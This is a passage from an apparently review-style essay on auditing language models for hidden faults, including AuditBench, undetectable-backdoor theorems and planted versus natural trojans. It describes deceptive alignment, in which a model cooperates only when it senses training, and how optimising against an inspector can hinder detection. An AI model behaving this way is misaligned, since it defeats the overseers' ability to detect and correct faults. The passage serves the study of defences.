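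In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often an investigator found a behaviour that was always present, which is easier than ruling out rare faults. Their results therefore don't necessarily contradict Casper and colleagues, even though the most successful tools used prompts and not the target's internals. A 40-bit trigger would defeat both plain chat and prompting with a helper model.

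AuditBench also compared tools more than levels of access. An auditor with the weights can still use every black-box tool, so the poor results for white-box tools show that those tools need work without showing that the access is useless. Some of the best prompting tools, such as text completion, need more than a chat window, and a commercial service may not allow them. AuditBench also left out further training, the white-box method that did best in the UK auditing game.

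AuditBench therefore supports starting an audit with well-designed questions, but it is weak evidence that questions are enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access, which is another reason to start with questions.

The undetectable-backdoor theorems show that white-box access is not always enough either. If the attacker tampered only with the random numbers used in training, the backdoor may be undetectable from the weights, but checking where those numbers came from could expose the tampering. Christiano and colleagues similarly note that someone with the original key could easily detect their scrambled backdoors. These examples support Casper and colleagues' case for outside-the-box access, although a dishonest developer could falsify the records.

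### Natural faults and shared training

Researchers usually test an inspector on faults they have planted, so that they know the right answers. The resulting true-positive rate applies only to similar faults. Suppose an inspector catches 95% of planted faults, but only half of the faults in real models resemble them. Its true-positive rate on real faults could be from 47.5% to 97.5%, depending on how many of the other half it catches.

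Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training can leave clearer traces than ordinary training, so planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Natural faults make it harder to decide what counts as a false alarm. The TrojAI programme found "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. If a test labels such a model clean because nobody planted a backdoor in it, an inspector that detects the shortcut, a real weakness, will be scored as giving a false positive.

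Christiano and colleagues discuss a related problem, *deceptive alignment*, in which a model may learn to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to stop when those signs are missing. This resembles a backdoor, but the guarantees from their game do not carry over, because they depend on an attacker having to make the backdoor work for a random trigger. They also find learning-based defences unsatisfying here, because a similar learning process would have produced the fault.

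The same concern applies to an inspector that shares the target's training data or starts as a copy of the target. Suppose a target gives wrong answers in 5% of cases. If an inspector misses 10% of these errors, 0.5% of all cases contain an uncaught error. If shared training makes it miss half of them, this rises to 2.5%. It is uncertain how much shared training matters in practice, because the errors that Stanford's networks shared with the scan-reading product probably came mainly from the scans themselves.

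Optimising a model against a particular inspector can also make the model harder for that inspector to read. Christiano and colleagues see more promise in defences that examine how a model reaches an answer, as the depth check does for decision trees. Such a defence might recognise the mechanism a model uses to detect that it is in training, whether or not anyone planted that mechanism. They know of few such defences so far, and a neural network has no obvious equivalent of a tree's depth.
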